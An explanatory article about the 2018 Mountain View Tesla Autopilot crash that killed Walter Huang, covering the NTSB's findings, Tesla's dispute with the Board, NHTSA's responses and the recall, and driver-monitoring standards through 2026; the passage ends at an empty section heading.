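# The 2018 Mountain View Tesla crash that killed Walter Huang: what the NTSB found and what followed

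## The crash and the investigation

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer on his way to work, died in hospital. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was steering the car and controlling its speed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, or the Board), the US agency that investigates transport crashes, studied the case for almost two years. It concluded in February 2020 that the car and the driver had together caused the crash, and that a damaged safety device in front of the barrier had made Huang's injuries worse.

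The Board had already investigated the first fatal crash in the United States of a vehicle operating in a partial automation mode, a May 2016 collision in Williston, Florida. That collision is the first case listed in NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*. Mountain View is the second fatal case on the list, and the third is a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida. All three cars were Teslas.

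### The Board, the system and the road

The NTSB cannot make rules and works instead through safety recommendations. It told the US Senate that it sets no operating standards and certifies no organisations, people or equipment. A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can set vehicle safety rules and compel recalls. If the NTSB finds fault with a car's design, it can ask the manufacturer to change the design and NHTSA to require the change, but it cannot force either to act. Its formal statement of why a crash happened, the "probable cause", does not assign legal liability.

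Autopilot, as Huang used it, combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a distance from a slower vehicle ahead. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. The combination is Level 2, which means that the system both steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act at any moment.

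The driver must therefore monitor the system. The NTSB (2021), commenting on a federal proposal for automated vehicles, observed that people generally do this poorly, and that someone who has watched a system work reliably for a long time may not respond properly when it needs help. This loss of watchfulness is called automation complacency. Carmakers try to counter it with driver monitoring, in which the car judges whether the driver is paying attention. Huang's Tesla did this by sensing torque (turning force) on the steering wheel, so where the crash data show that the car did not detect his hands, this strictly means that it detected no torque.

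Southbound US-101 has six lanes at the crash site, according to the NTSB's investigation page, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The far-left lane is a carpool lane that exits to State Route 85. Huang was in the lane next to it, second from the left, which is a carpool lane that continues along US-101. A paved wedge called the gore area opens between the two lanes where they split. White lines mark its edges, and driving into it is a moving violation, as NDTV noted. Because the exit is on the left, the gore area was on Huang's left, and his car needed only to drift across a painted line to enter it.

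Further along, a concrete median barrier separates the two roadways, and its blunt end faces approaching traffic. A crash attenuator, a cushion that folds up like an accordion to absorb a vehicle's energy, covers that end. On 23 March the attenuator did not work because another car had crushed it eleven days earlier and nobody had repaired it.

### The last nineteen minutes

The Board published a preliminary report on 7 June 2018. Its facts came largely from data the car had recorded, and it included no finding of cause. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* reproduced the report's chronology.

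Huang used Autopilot four times during the 32-minute trip, the last time continuously for 18 minutes 55 seconds until the car hit the barrier. During that last period, the car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert for him to put his hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final minute, it detected his hands on the wheel three times, for a total of 34 seconds, but not in the last six seconds. He had set the cruise control to 75 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit.

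In February 2020 the Board gave more detailed figures for the last ten seconds, taken from log data on a memory card in the car. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) reported them. The two accounts compare as follows, with times counted back from the impact.

| Event | Preliminary report, June 2018 | Board's release, February 2020 |
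|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | At 8 seconds, at about 65 mph | From 10 to 6 seconds, at 64–66 mph and about 83 feet behind |
| Steering to the left begins | 7 seconds | 5.9 seconds, about 560 feet from the attenuator |
| Hands not detected | Last 6 seconds | From the steering movement until impact |
| No vehicle ahead | 4 seconds | 3.9 seconds, 375 feet from the attenuator |
| Car speeds up | From 3 seconds, 62 to 70.8 mph | From about 3.9 seconds, 61.9 to 70.8 mph |

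The accounts disagree by about a second on when the car began to steer left. Reports of the 2020 meeting, such as the one in The Almanac, a local newspaper, put it at "about six seconds" before the crash. On the 2018 figures, the car started to turn a second before the final hands-off period, so Huang may still have had a hand on the wheel, but on the 2020 figures Autosteer detected no torque from him when the turn began. The 2020 timing is probably better because it is more precise and agrees with the distance the Board gave alongside it, since a car that covers 560 feet in 5.9 seconds averages about 65 mph.

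After the turn, the vehicle Huang had been following was no longer in front of him, and the cruise control began to bring the car back up towards 75 mph. Over the last three seconds, the car sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph and covered about 89 metres. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the extra 8.8 mph raised the car's kinetic energy by about 30 percent. An intact attenuator would have had to absorb that extra energy, but the attenuator was already crushed, so most of it went into the car and the barrier.

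The forward collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. Huang did not brake or steer away. The Board's staff could not determine why Autosteer turned left.

The impact spun the car counterclockwise and tore off its front section. The car then collided with a Mazda 3, whose driver suffered minor injuries, and an Audi A4, whose driver was unhurt. The crash also broke open the high-voltage battery, which caught fire. Bystanders found Huang belted in his seat and pulled him out before the flames engulfed the car. He died of blunt-force injuries from the collision.

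Firefighters put out the fire with about 200 gallons of water and foam, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Model X in California Crash Sped Up Seconds Before Impact* (Fortune, 2018). The battery smoked and vented audibly at the impound lot that afternoon. On 28 March, five days after the crash, it reignited and the fire service had to return. The Board later addressed the lessons of the fire response in a separate study of electric-vehicle battery fires.

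### Tesla's removal from the investigation

The NTSB usually lets the companies involved in a crash take part in its investigation as "parties". A party supplies technical staff, shares information with the investigators, and signs an agreement not to release or analyse investigative information on its own. Tesla signed the agreement, but within three weeks of the crash it was no longer a party to the investigation.

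On 27 March the Board said it did not yet know whether an automated system had been in use, and Tesla said it had been unable to recover the car's logs. Tesla also wrote that, out of respect for the family's privacy, it would share no more until the investigation was over. Late on Friday 30 March, it published a second post, which Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation* reprinted in full. Tesla wrote that Autopilot had been on, with the following distance set to its minimum, and that Huang had received "several visual and one audible hands-on warning earlier in the ...". It said the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash, and that he had not acted despite having a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres. Tesla blamed the crushed attenuator for the severity of the crash.

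In the same post, Tesla defended Autopilot's overall record. It reported one death per 320 million miles in its cars with Autopilot hardware, against one per 86 million miles for all US vehicles, and concluded that a driver of such a Tesla was 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. The comparison is weak evidence about Autopilot because it covers every mile driven in cars with the hardware, whether or not the system was on, and compares Teslas with the whole national fleet.

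A Board spokesman said on 1 April that the agency was unhappy with the release. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter the next day that NHTSA regulated cars and the NTSB was only "an advisory body". He added that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, telephoned Musk on 6 April to explain the party rules and warn him that the Board typically removed companies that broke them. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party.

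Four days later, after the family had hired lawyers, Tesla issued another statement denying moral and legal liability. According to Fortune's timeline of the dispute, *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), Tesla argued that the crash could only have happened because Huang had taken his attention off the road, even though the car had warned him several times. Tesla added that he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that spot.

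Sumwalt telephoned Musk on 11 April to remove Tesla as a party to the investigation. According to Sumwalt, Musk hung up during the call. Sumwalt confirmed the removal the next day in a letter, in which the NTSB (2018) objected that Tesla had released its statement without notice or consultation, and that the statement was incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause.

Tesla, however, said that it had chosen to withdraw on Tuesday, 10 April, the day before the call. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reproduced Tesla's full statement, in which the company said it withdrew because the Board wanted it to stay silent during an investigation of 12 to 24 months, while it felt bound to correct misleading claims that Autopilot was unsafe. Tesla also accused the Board of releasing partial information to the media in breach of the Board's own rules, and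 of caring more about headlines than safety. But Tesla announced the withdrawal only late on Wednesday, and Fortune (2018) reported that it did so to pre-empt its removal.

Tesla had a fair point about delay, since owners were driving cars with the same system every day and the Board's findings were nearly two years off. But its own releases were an example of what worried the Board. Although the preliminary report later confirmed the figures in the 30 March post, Tesla did not mention that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, or that Autosteer had turned the car towards the barrier and the cruise control had then sped it up. A reader of Tesla's account in April 2018 would have pictured a driver ignoring warnings as the car approached the barrier, but the car gave no warnings during the approach.

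Tesla's removal from the investigation had limited practical effect. Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* explained that Tesla might no longer see some of the evidence before publication. The NTSB kept its legal power to obtain information from Tesla's engineers, and the two continued to work together on other investigations, including one into a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California.

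### The evidence and the probable cause

The Board opened its public file on the crash (the docket) on 19 June 2019 with more than 500 pages of factual material, and added about 500 more on 11 February 2020, the trade magazine ISHN reported. The second batch drew wide press coverage because it included phone records and the family's account of earlier trouble with Autopilot on the same stretch of road. Neither batch contained analysis, which the Board presented on 25 February 2020 at a public meeting in Washington, where it adopted 23 findings, nine new recommendations and a statement of probable cause.

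The NTSB's probable cause statement gives two causes. Autopilot steered the car into the gore area "due to system limitations", and Huang did not respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on the system. The Board was less certain about the source of the distraction, which it described as "likely from a cell phone game application".

The Board said the car's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash by making it easier for Huang to become complacent and inattentive. This was its clearest disagreement with Tesla's April 2018 account, which also held that Huang was not watching the road but treated that as the whole explanation.

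The Board cited the damaged attenuator only as a reason Huang's injuries were so severe, since a working one would not have kept the car in its lane. Investigators said at the meeting that Huang would probably have lived if the attenuator had been working. The Board found that it was still damaged because the California Highway Patrol had failed to report the damage after the earlier crash, and because the maintenance division of the California Department of Transportation had systemic problems in repairing safety hardware on time.

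## Why Autopilot left the lane and did not brake

The Board attributed Autopilot's part in the crash to "system limitations". The term covers both the steering error that took the car out of its lane and the failure of the collision warning and automatic braking systems to activate.

### The steering error

Autosteer depends on painted lines. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the driver of the Tesla in the Williston crash could use Autosteer whenever the system detected lane markings. Huang's Model X, a later car, also had Autosteer.

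A lane-keeping system can use the lines on each side of an ordinary lane to steer toward the middle. At the left exit on US-101, the line between Huang's lane and the exit lane split into two lines that spread apart, with the gore area between them. The nearer line was the left edge of Huang's lane, and the farther one was the right edge of the exit lane. If the nearer line was too faint to detect and the farther one was bright, the software could mistake the farther line for the edge of Huang's lane. The lane would then appear to widen to the left, and a car steering toward its middle would drift into the gore. Where the gore is 10 feet wide, the apparent middle is five feet to the left of the true one, and it keeps moving left as the gore widens.

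The state of the road fits this explanation. Investigators drove Huang's route two days after the crash, and the left lane line faded at that point, according to ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020). The station reported as fact that Autopilot had followed a bolder line into the barrier. The Board's staff, however, told the February 2020 meeting that faded paint may have caused the error but that they could not say for certain, The Almanac reported. Video from the car might have settled the question, but investigator Don Karol said none was available because the crash had heavily damaged the car's computer. The surviving log data showed when the car turned but not which line, if any, Autosteer was following.

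The Board found that Autopilot had made a "left steering movement toward" this gore area days before the crash, and that Huang had caught it in time, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Huang told relatives that this had happened there several times. His family said he had complained about it as recently as four days before he died, ABC7 News reported.

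The Board's finding is stronger evidence than the relatives' memory of what Huang told them, but the two are consistent. Repeated errors at one spot suggest a lasting problem with the road layout or with how the software interpreted it, rather than a one-off fault. They do not show that the paint was the cause, since other permanent features of the exit could have had the same effect.

Tesla called Autosteer a "beta" and believed the label would keep drivers alert to the system's faults. At the board meeting, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg argued that problems are foreseeable when a safety-critical system has known bugs, and that a warning is not a robust safeguard. Michael Graham, a board member and former test pilot, said that Tesla's customers were in effect test drivers, and Karol confirmed that they had no training for that role.

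After the crash, Tesla updated the software to alert drivers sooner when the car did not detect their hands on the wheel or could not stay centred in its lane. The lane alert helps only if the software detects that it has lost the lane. If Autosteer was tracking the wrong line on 23 March, it may not have detected a problem.

### Why the car sped up and did not brake

After the turn, the cruise control no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it sped the car up. It was working normally, since it regulates speed by the gap to other vehicles. The family's lawyer said in a statement that Autopilot had sped up when it should have braked, which is also accurate.

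Two other systems were meant to stop the car for an obstacle: forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver does not react. The Board found that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance system to detect a crash attenuator, and that NHTSA did not require it to. NHTSA's tests at the time used other vehicles as the obstacle. Tests with a stopped vehicle ahead went no higher than 45 mph for warnings and 25 mph for braking, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two later crashes of Ford cars. Huang's car was travelling at about 71 mph, and the obstacle was a crash attenuator.

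Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, found the silence striking when the preliminary report came out in 2018. He said the car's forward radar "must surely have sensed" the highly reflective attenuator, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*.

He may well have been right, because a car's radar can detect an object without the car braking for it. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but echoes from overpasses and bridge supports can produce false detections of stationary ones. The NTSB explained in the Ford report that manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold braking when radar alone detects a stationary obstacle. In one of those crashes, in Philadelphia in 2024, the system combining radar and camera data detected a stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact. It did not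 request braking, because confidence in the detection was low and the camera had detected no threat.

This reasoning explains the lack of braking better than the lack of a warning. A false alarm is less dangerous than needless hard braking on a motorway, so carmakers can set a lower threshold for alerts than for braking. Ford's system did request an alert in Philadelphia, though only in the last 0.2 seconds. Humphreys's point is therefore strongest when applied to the missing warning. But no published evidence establishes what the Tesla's radar recorded, and the Board's explanation does not depend on a sensor failure.

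The Board found that collision avoidance systems must be able to detect roadside safety hardware and work at high speed before driving automation can be safe on fast roads. Templeton (2020), in *NTSB comes down hard on Tesla, Driver Monitoring, AEB*, thought that "must" came close to demanding perfection. He argued that emergency braking had spread because a system that worked in only some cases was still better than none, and that a strict standard at the start would have kept it off the market. He accepted that regulators could now ask for more.

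### Limiting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for

The Board also argued, as it had since the Williston crash, that a car should not let its driver use automation outside the roads and conditions the system is designed for (its operational design domain).

Tesla told owners in the manual that Autosteer was for highways where ramps control entry and exit. The Williston driver was using it on US Highway 27A, a divided highway without controlled access, when a truck turned across his path. The software still let him use Autosteer there. It treated the road as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph.

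In that report, the NTSB distinguished "hard" constraints, which the system enforces, from "soft" ones, which are only cautions to the driver. The rule about road types was soft. Tesla could have made it hard, since its software already classified roads from map data and enforced other limits automatically. For example, the software capped the cruise speed at 45 mph where it could not detect a speed limit.

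In September 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers (Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo) to build in safeguards that would confine automation to the conditions it was designed for. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists this request as H-17-41, alongside H-17-42, which asked for better ways to monitor the driver's engagement.

The Board expected answers within 90 days. Five of the companies replied in time and said they would comply, but Tesla did not reply. At the February 2020 meeting, Sumwalt said 881 days had passed and the Board had "heard nothing". Hawkins (2021) reported that Tesla had still not answered in October 2021, four years after the request.

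Like Tesla, the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, had not responded to the Board's recommendations from the earlier crash, although the law required the department to do so. Beene and Levin (2020) noted this from the Board's records in *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*.

The NTSB warned in 2020 that more crashes would follow if Tesla did not limit where Autopilot worked. Templeton thought this warning was odd in a report on the Mountain View crash, because Autopilot was designed to operate on US-101. He added that US-101 was the second-closest highway to Tesla's headquarters, so it was probably one of the first roads Tesla had in mind.

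His objection holds for this crash. US-101 is a motorway with ramps, and Tesla's manual allowed Autosteer there, so a safeguard based on road type would not have stopped Huang from using it. An operational design domain can also include more specific conditions, such as the state of the lane markings. But to enforce such a limit, the car would have to recognise when a line was too faint to trust, and Autosteer may have failed to do that here. A map of known trouble spots might have helped, but someone would have had to compile it and keep it up to date.

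The Board's case for restricting where Autopilot works is much stronger for the other two fatal crashes. In Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a road that was not a motorway. A limit based on road type would have kept Autosteer off in both places. In Mountain View, Autopilot failed on a road where Tesla meant people to use it, and restricting where it works does not solve that problem.

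### NHTSA's reply in June 2020

At the February 2020 meeting, Board members were as critical of NHTSA as of Tesla. NHTSA had sent teams to 14 Tesla crashes in which it suspected Autopilot was in use and had taken no action against the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator’s ‘Misguided’ Approach* (2020). The Board called NHTSA's hands-off approach "misguided." NHTSA (2020) answered the recommendations one by one in a letter of 22 June 2020.

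In recommendation H-20-1, the Board asked NHTSA to expand the crash-avoidance tests in its New Car Assessment Program, which gives new cars their star ratings, to include common obstacles such as traffic safety hardware and crossing vehicles. NHTSA replied that research was under way and that it had sought comments on nine draft test procedures in November 2019. The work it described dealt with cross-traffic, left turns, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The reply did not mention barriers or attenuators, the kind of obstacle Huang's car hit. NHTSA asked the Board to rate the reply as acceptable and keep the recommendation open.

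In recommendation H-20-2, the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, its foreseeable misuse, and drivers' ability to use it outside the conditions it was designed for posed an unreasonable safety risk, and to make Tesla correct any defect it found. NHTSA replied that Level 2 systems require an attentive driver at all times, that many manufacturers sold them, and that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted. It asked the NTSB to close the recommendation.

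That reply restated the driver's duty to pay attention, and the Board accepted that Autopilot needed an attentive driver. The reply did not really address the Board's question of whether a design that made inattention easy and predictable was itself defective.

**H-17-38: verify the limits on use.** The Board had first asked in 2017 for a method of checking that manufacturers really do restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA called this goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical", and unlikely to change the available technology. It gave several reasons:

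- The conditions include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and they interact.
- Level 2 systems differ greatly from one another, and manufacturers can change them after sale through software updates.
- US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. NHTSA thought a standard that fitted every system would be extraordinarily difficult to write, if not impossible.
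- If a car allows automation only on mapped roads, testers cannot easily examine its other safeguards on a closed track.

NHTSA asked the Board to close this recommendation too. Its objections are reasonable if the Board wanted a single test for every system in every condition, which is how NHTSA interpreted the request. They are weaker against a narrower check, in which testers would drive the car on a type of road that the manufacturer's manual rules out and see whether the system switches on. This check would have exposed the gap in the Williston case.

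NHTSA gave a similar answer about H-15-4, an older recommendation to test collision avoidance at high speeds, saying it might consider new test conditions once it finished its research.

### The defect investigation and the recall

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Autopilot in June 2016, after the Williston crash. It closed that case without identifying a defect trend, but noted that it had not ruled out a defect. It opened a new investigation in 2021 and upgraded it the following year. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) described the work as an analysis of crashes, human factors, vehicle performance and the technology for keeping drivers engaged. This was largely the evaluation that the Board had requested in H-20-2.

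NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to The Washington Times (2024). Another 145 involved slippery roads, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role.

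On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of every car it had built with any version of Autopilot, about 2.03 million in the United States. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, which had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of the total, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

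NHTSA soon doubted that the update worked. On 25 April 2024 it closed the defect investigation and opened a review of the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gave the reasons:

- It had identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the update.
- Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had issued other updates on related problems without making them part of the recall.

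NHTSA's own tests added to the doubt about Tesla's recall. With the cabin camera obscured, testers could not identify a difference between updated and older cars in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have publicly announced that it has finished its review.

The recall addressed only part of what happened in Mountain View, namely misuse and drivers who stop paying attention. Tesla did not declare it a defect that Autosteer could follow the wrong line into a gore, or that the car could not detect an attenuator.

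### The braking rule and the position in 2026

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. Most must comply by 1 September 2029. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule sets no minimum reduction in speed.

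Braking can save lives even when it does not prevent a collision. In its Ford report, the NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 62 mph must start braking hard at least 146 feet from a stationary vehicle to stop in time. If a car at 74 mph brakes equally hard from the same distance, it hits at about 39 mph. By the same arithmetic, a car at 71 mph, the speed of Huang's Tesla, would hit at roughly 34 mph, with less than a quarter of the energy it had before braking.

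But the rule would not have required Huang's car to brake. Its tests for obstacles other than pedestrians use a vehicle ahead that is stopped, slower or slowing down. A carmaker could pass all of them in 2029 with a car that does not react to a crash attenuator. Better sensors may close this gap in practice.

The star ratings have the same gap. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Jennifer Homendy complained in March 2026 that a car could still earn five stars in the United States with no collision-prevention technology. Homendy had criticised NHTSA as a Board member in 2020 and by then chaired the Board. Shepardson reported that another member, Thomas Chapman, accused NHTSA at the same meeting of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance systems.

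The three recommendations stood as follows in spring 2026:

| Recommendation | What NHTSA asked for in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H-20-1, test against roadside hardware | Keep open, rated acceptable | Not among those the Board closed in its March 2026 report |
| H-20-2, evaluate Autopilot for defects | Close | Open, with NHTSA's response rated acceptable |
| H-17-38, verify limits on use | Close | Not among those the Board closed in its March 2026 report |

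NTSB (2026) addressed limits again, asking the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for partial automation that include maximum speeds based on what each system can do. Such a speed cap could apply on a road like US-101, where a limit based on road type would not.

In January 2026, Tesla announced that new cars would no longer include Autosteer, the lane-keeping half of Autopilot. About two million cars covered by the recall had already been built with some version of the system. Buyers who want automatic steering must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also a Level 2 system. NHTSA is investigating that product too. According to heise online's *Tesla's remote control function*, the agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, over concerns that include crashes in poor visibility and whether the system warns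 drivers adequately.

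## The driver's attention, his phone and his employer

The Board named Huang's failure to respond as the second cause. Investigators had no video from the car, so they had to judge his attention from the force he put on the steering wheel and the data on his phone.

### What wheel torque measures

The torque sensor behind Autopilot's warnings could miss a hand that rested on the wheel and moved with it, because such a hand applies almost no turning force. Templeton complained that the Board kept treating undetected hands as hands off the wheel, when Tesla drivers often hold it without applying torque. His criticism was fair, and Huang may have had a hand on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. But Huang made no attempt to steer away from the barrier.

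The system can also make the opposite, more dangerous error of accepting a tug at the wheel as a sign of attention while the driver is looking at a phone. Templeton thought Huang had probably learned to hold the wheel and the phone together and to nudge the wheel half-consciously before a warning came. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the data. The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the final minute, but those readings don't indicate where he was looking.

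The system also did not always alert Huang when it detected no hands on the wheel. It did not detect his hands for about a third of the final Autopilot stretch, according to Shepardson's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems*. That stretch lasted 18 minutes 55 seconds, so the total was a little over six minutes. All three alerts came in the first four minutes. Even if the car detected no torque at all in those four minutes, it must have detected none for about two of the last 15, when it gave no alert.

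Ensar Becic, the Board's specialist in human performance and automation, told the February 2020 meeting that wheel torque "is a poor surrogate measure" of a driver's attention, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. The Board had already criticised Tesla's design in 2019, after a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City. Consumer Reports noted that the Board had found the design let drivers disengage too easily from driving.

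Tesla's update after the Mountain View crash made the hands-off warnings come sooner. Its newest cars in 2020 had a camera facing the cabin, but Templeton wrote that Tesla was not yet using it. By 2024 the camera was evidently part of the monitoring, since NHTSA's testers covered it when checking whether the 2023 recall had changed the warnings.

In 2017, the NTSB asked six carmakers for better driver monitoring (H-17-42). Its 2026 report on the Ford crashes still rated one carmaker's response as unacceptable. The report did not name the company, but the NTSB had given Tesla that rating in 2020, according to ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*.

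### The game on the phone

Huang's iPhone belonged to Apple. With Apple's help, investigators recovered logs showing that the game "Three Kingdoms" was active during the trip. ABC7 News reported that he had also played it on his drive to work every day that week.

The game was active on Huang's phone, but that doesn't prove he was playing it. Investigators wrote in the case file that most players hold the phone with both hands, but that they could not tell from the logs whether Huang was holding it or how much he was interacting with the game when he crashed. Two-handed play also fits poorly with most of the final minute, when the car detected torque on the steering wheel three times. He may have been playing with one hand, stopping and starting, or not playing at all for part of that time. The last six seconds are consistent with two-handed play, but also with daydreaming.

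News reports disagree about which game it was. Shepardson described it as a word-building game, and The Nation Thailand described it as a strategy game. *Family of Apple engineer killed in EV crash* (Graf, 2024) reports that Tesla identified it as Sega's *Total War: Three Kingdoms*. The difference has some relevance to the evidence because how players hold the phone depends on the game.

The Board inferred that Huang was distracted because he took no evasive action and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel. Together these were "consistent with a person distracted by a portable electronic device", as CollisionWeek reported. Because this was an inference, the Board used the word "likely" in its statement of probable cause. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, sounded more certain at the February 2020 meeting. He listed things a driver must not do on Autopilot, ending with video games, and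 said "that's precisely what we found that this driver was doing".

The NTSB's later reports also differ in how firmly they describe Huang's phone use. A 2025 report on a fatal crash in Excelsior, Wisconsin, kept the word "likely". The 2026 Ford report dropped it, stating that Huang "was playing a game on his phone", and called this a clear example of intentional misuse. It cited only the NTSB's own 2020 report for that, so the stronger wording does not reflect new evidence.

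In the family's lawsuit, Tesla obtained new evidence, a sworn statement from James Harding, an Apple engineering manager who had analysed unencrypted data from Huang's phone. Harding said the data suggested "possible user interaction, which might be a screen touch or button press". The family's lawyers replied that an open app did not prove Huang was playing. They also accused Tesla of hiding its questioning of Harding until the deadline for gathering evidence had passed, and the two sides fought in court over Apple's evidence.

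Harding's statement adds a little to Tesla's case. A touch would show that Huang was handling the phone, which the logs alone did not, but Harding said only that a touch was possible. Huang's daily habit, the active game and his lack of any reaction make it likely that the game distracted him, but none of them shows what he was doing in the last few seconds.

### Overreliance at a known trouble spot

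Huang knew that Autopilot had steered wrongly at this exit before, and Sumwalt found it hard to understand why he would look away there. Sumwalt said that a driver who knew his car would act "pretty squirrelly" in one place might at least be more vigilant there, even if he played a game for the rest of the ride. Huang last complained about the fault, by his family's account, in the same week that he was playing on his commute.

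Templeton noted that this history makes Autopilot look more defective but also makes Huang's trust in it stranger. He was surprised that the Board did not pursue the point further in its findings.

Automation complacency partly explains the driver's inattention. The Board says drivers may daydream because too little holds their attention, or may deliberately do something else. Studies cited in the Ford report found that drivers were more likely to do other things with a Level 2 system on than when driving manually. They did so considerably more with later systems, which could steer for longer without a break, than with earlier ones from the same carmaker.

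Huang's earlier trips probably encouraged the same inattention. The fault affected a few seconds of a long commute, and Autopilot may have given him little reason to watch the road the rest of the time.

This explains a habit of looking away better than it explains why Huang looked away at that exit. He may have lost track of where he was, as someone absorbed in a game easily could. He had also caught the error before, and may have trusted himself to catch it again. The evidence doesn't show which explanation, if either, is true.

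Many other drivers use their phones at the wheel, however. In a 2023 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, about 93 percent of drivers said that texting, emailing or reading on a handheld phone while driving was very or extremely dangerous. But 37 percent had read a text or email while driving in the previous 30 days, and 27 percent had typed or sent one.

Tesla responded that the driver must always be ready to intervene. The family's lawyer called Huang's use of Autopilot "foreseeable", given Tesla's claims about the system and how the company encouraged customers to use it. The Board's findings support part of each argument. If even a driver who knows about a specific fault can stop watching the road, more warnings in the manual are unlikely to help much, and the case for better monitoring is stronger.

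### Standards for driver monitoring

The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring in 2020, so carmakers could choose their own methods and time limits. The Board asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop standards that would minimise driver disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse (recommendation H-20-3). It also asked NHTSA to require monitoring that met those standards in all new Level 2 cars (H-20-4), and asked SAE to help write the standards (H-20-7).

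NHTSA replied in June 2020 that two SAE committees were already looking at driver monitoring and that it had a representative working with them. It said it would consider acting once the research was complete. The Board rated this response acceptable in 2021.

The collaboration produced little. SAE never answered the Board, and in July 2025 NHTSA told the Board's investigators that SAE had shown a lack of interest in developing the standards. NHTSA said it had enough expertise to write them alone. It presented early research results that November but had still not produced a standard by March 2026. NHTSA also planned to add driver monitoring to its star ratings, with a final decision due in 2029 and ratings including it from 2032.

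The European Union moved faster, requiring distraction warnings in new car models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. At 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, the system must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than 3.5 seconds.

The NTSB closed all three recommendations in March 2026. It rated SAE's action unacceptable. It rated NHTSA's acceptable because of the continuing research, a rating that seems generous after six years without a standard. The NTSB issued H-26-4 in their place and sent it to NHTSA on 14 April 2026. It again asked for mandatory monitoring in new Level 2 cars, but this time specified some of what the monitoring must do.

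Those details came from the two Ford crashes. The Fords had cameras that tracked the driver's eyes, a more direct measure than torque, and the cameras still failed to catch the inattention:

- In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances. Each glance reset the timer for the next warning. H-26-4 asks for warnings about short glances away that add up over time.
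- In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the system classified a person looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. H-26-4 asks for systems that can tell the difference.

The recommendation also asks for repeated alerts that use more than one kind of signal, timed to minimise how long the driver looks away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, already tests for phone use at the top of the wheel and for repeated glances away. A camera that met Euro NCAP's requirements would have been much more likely than Tesla's torque sensor to detect a driver playing a game.

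### A default lock on phones

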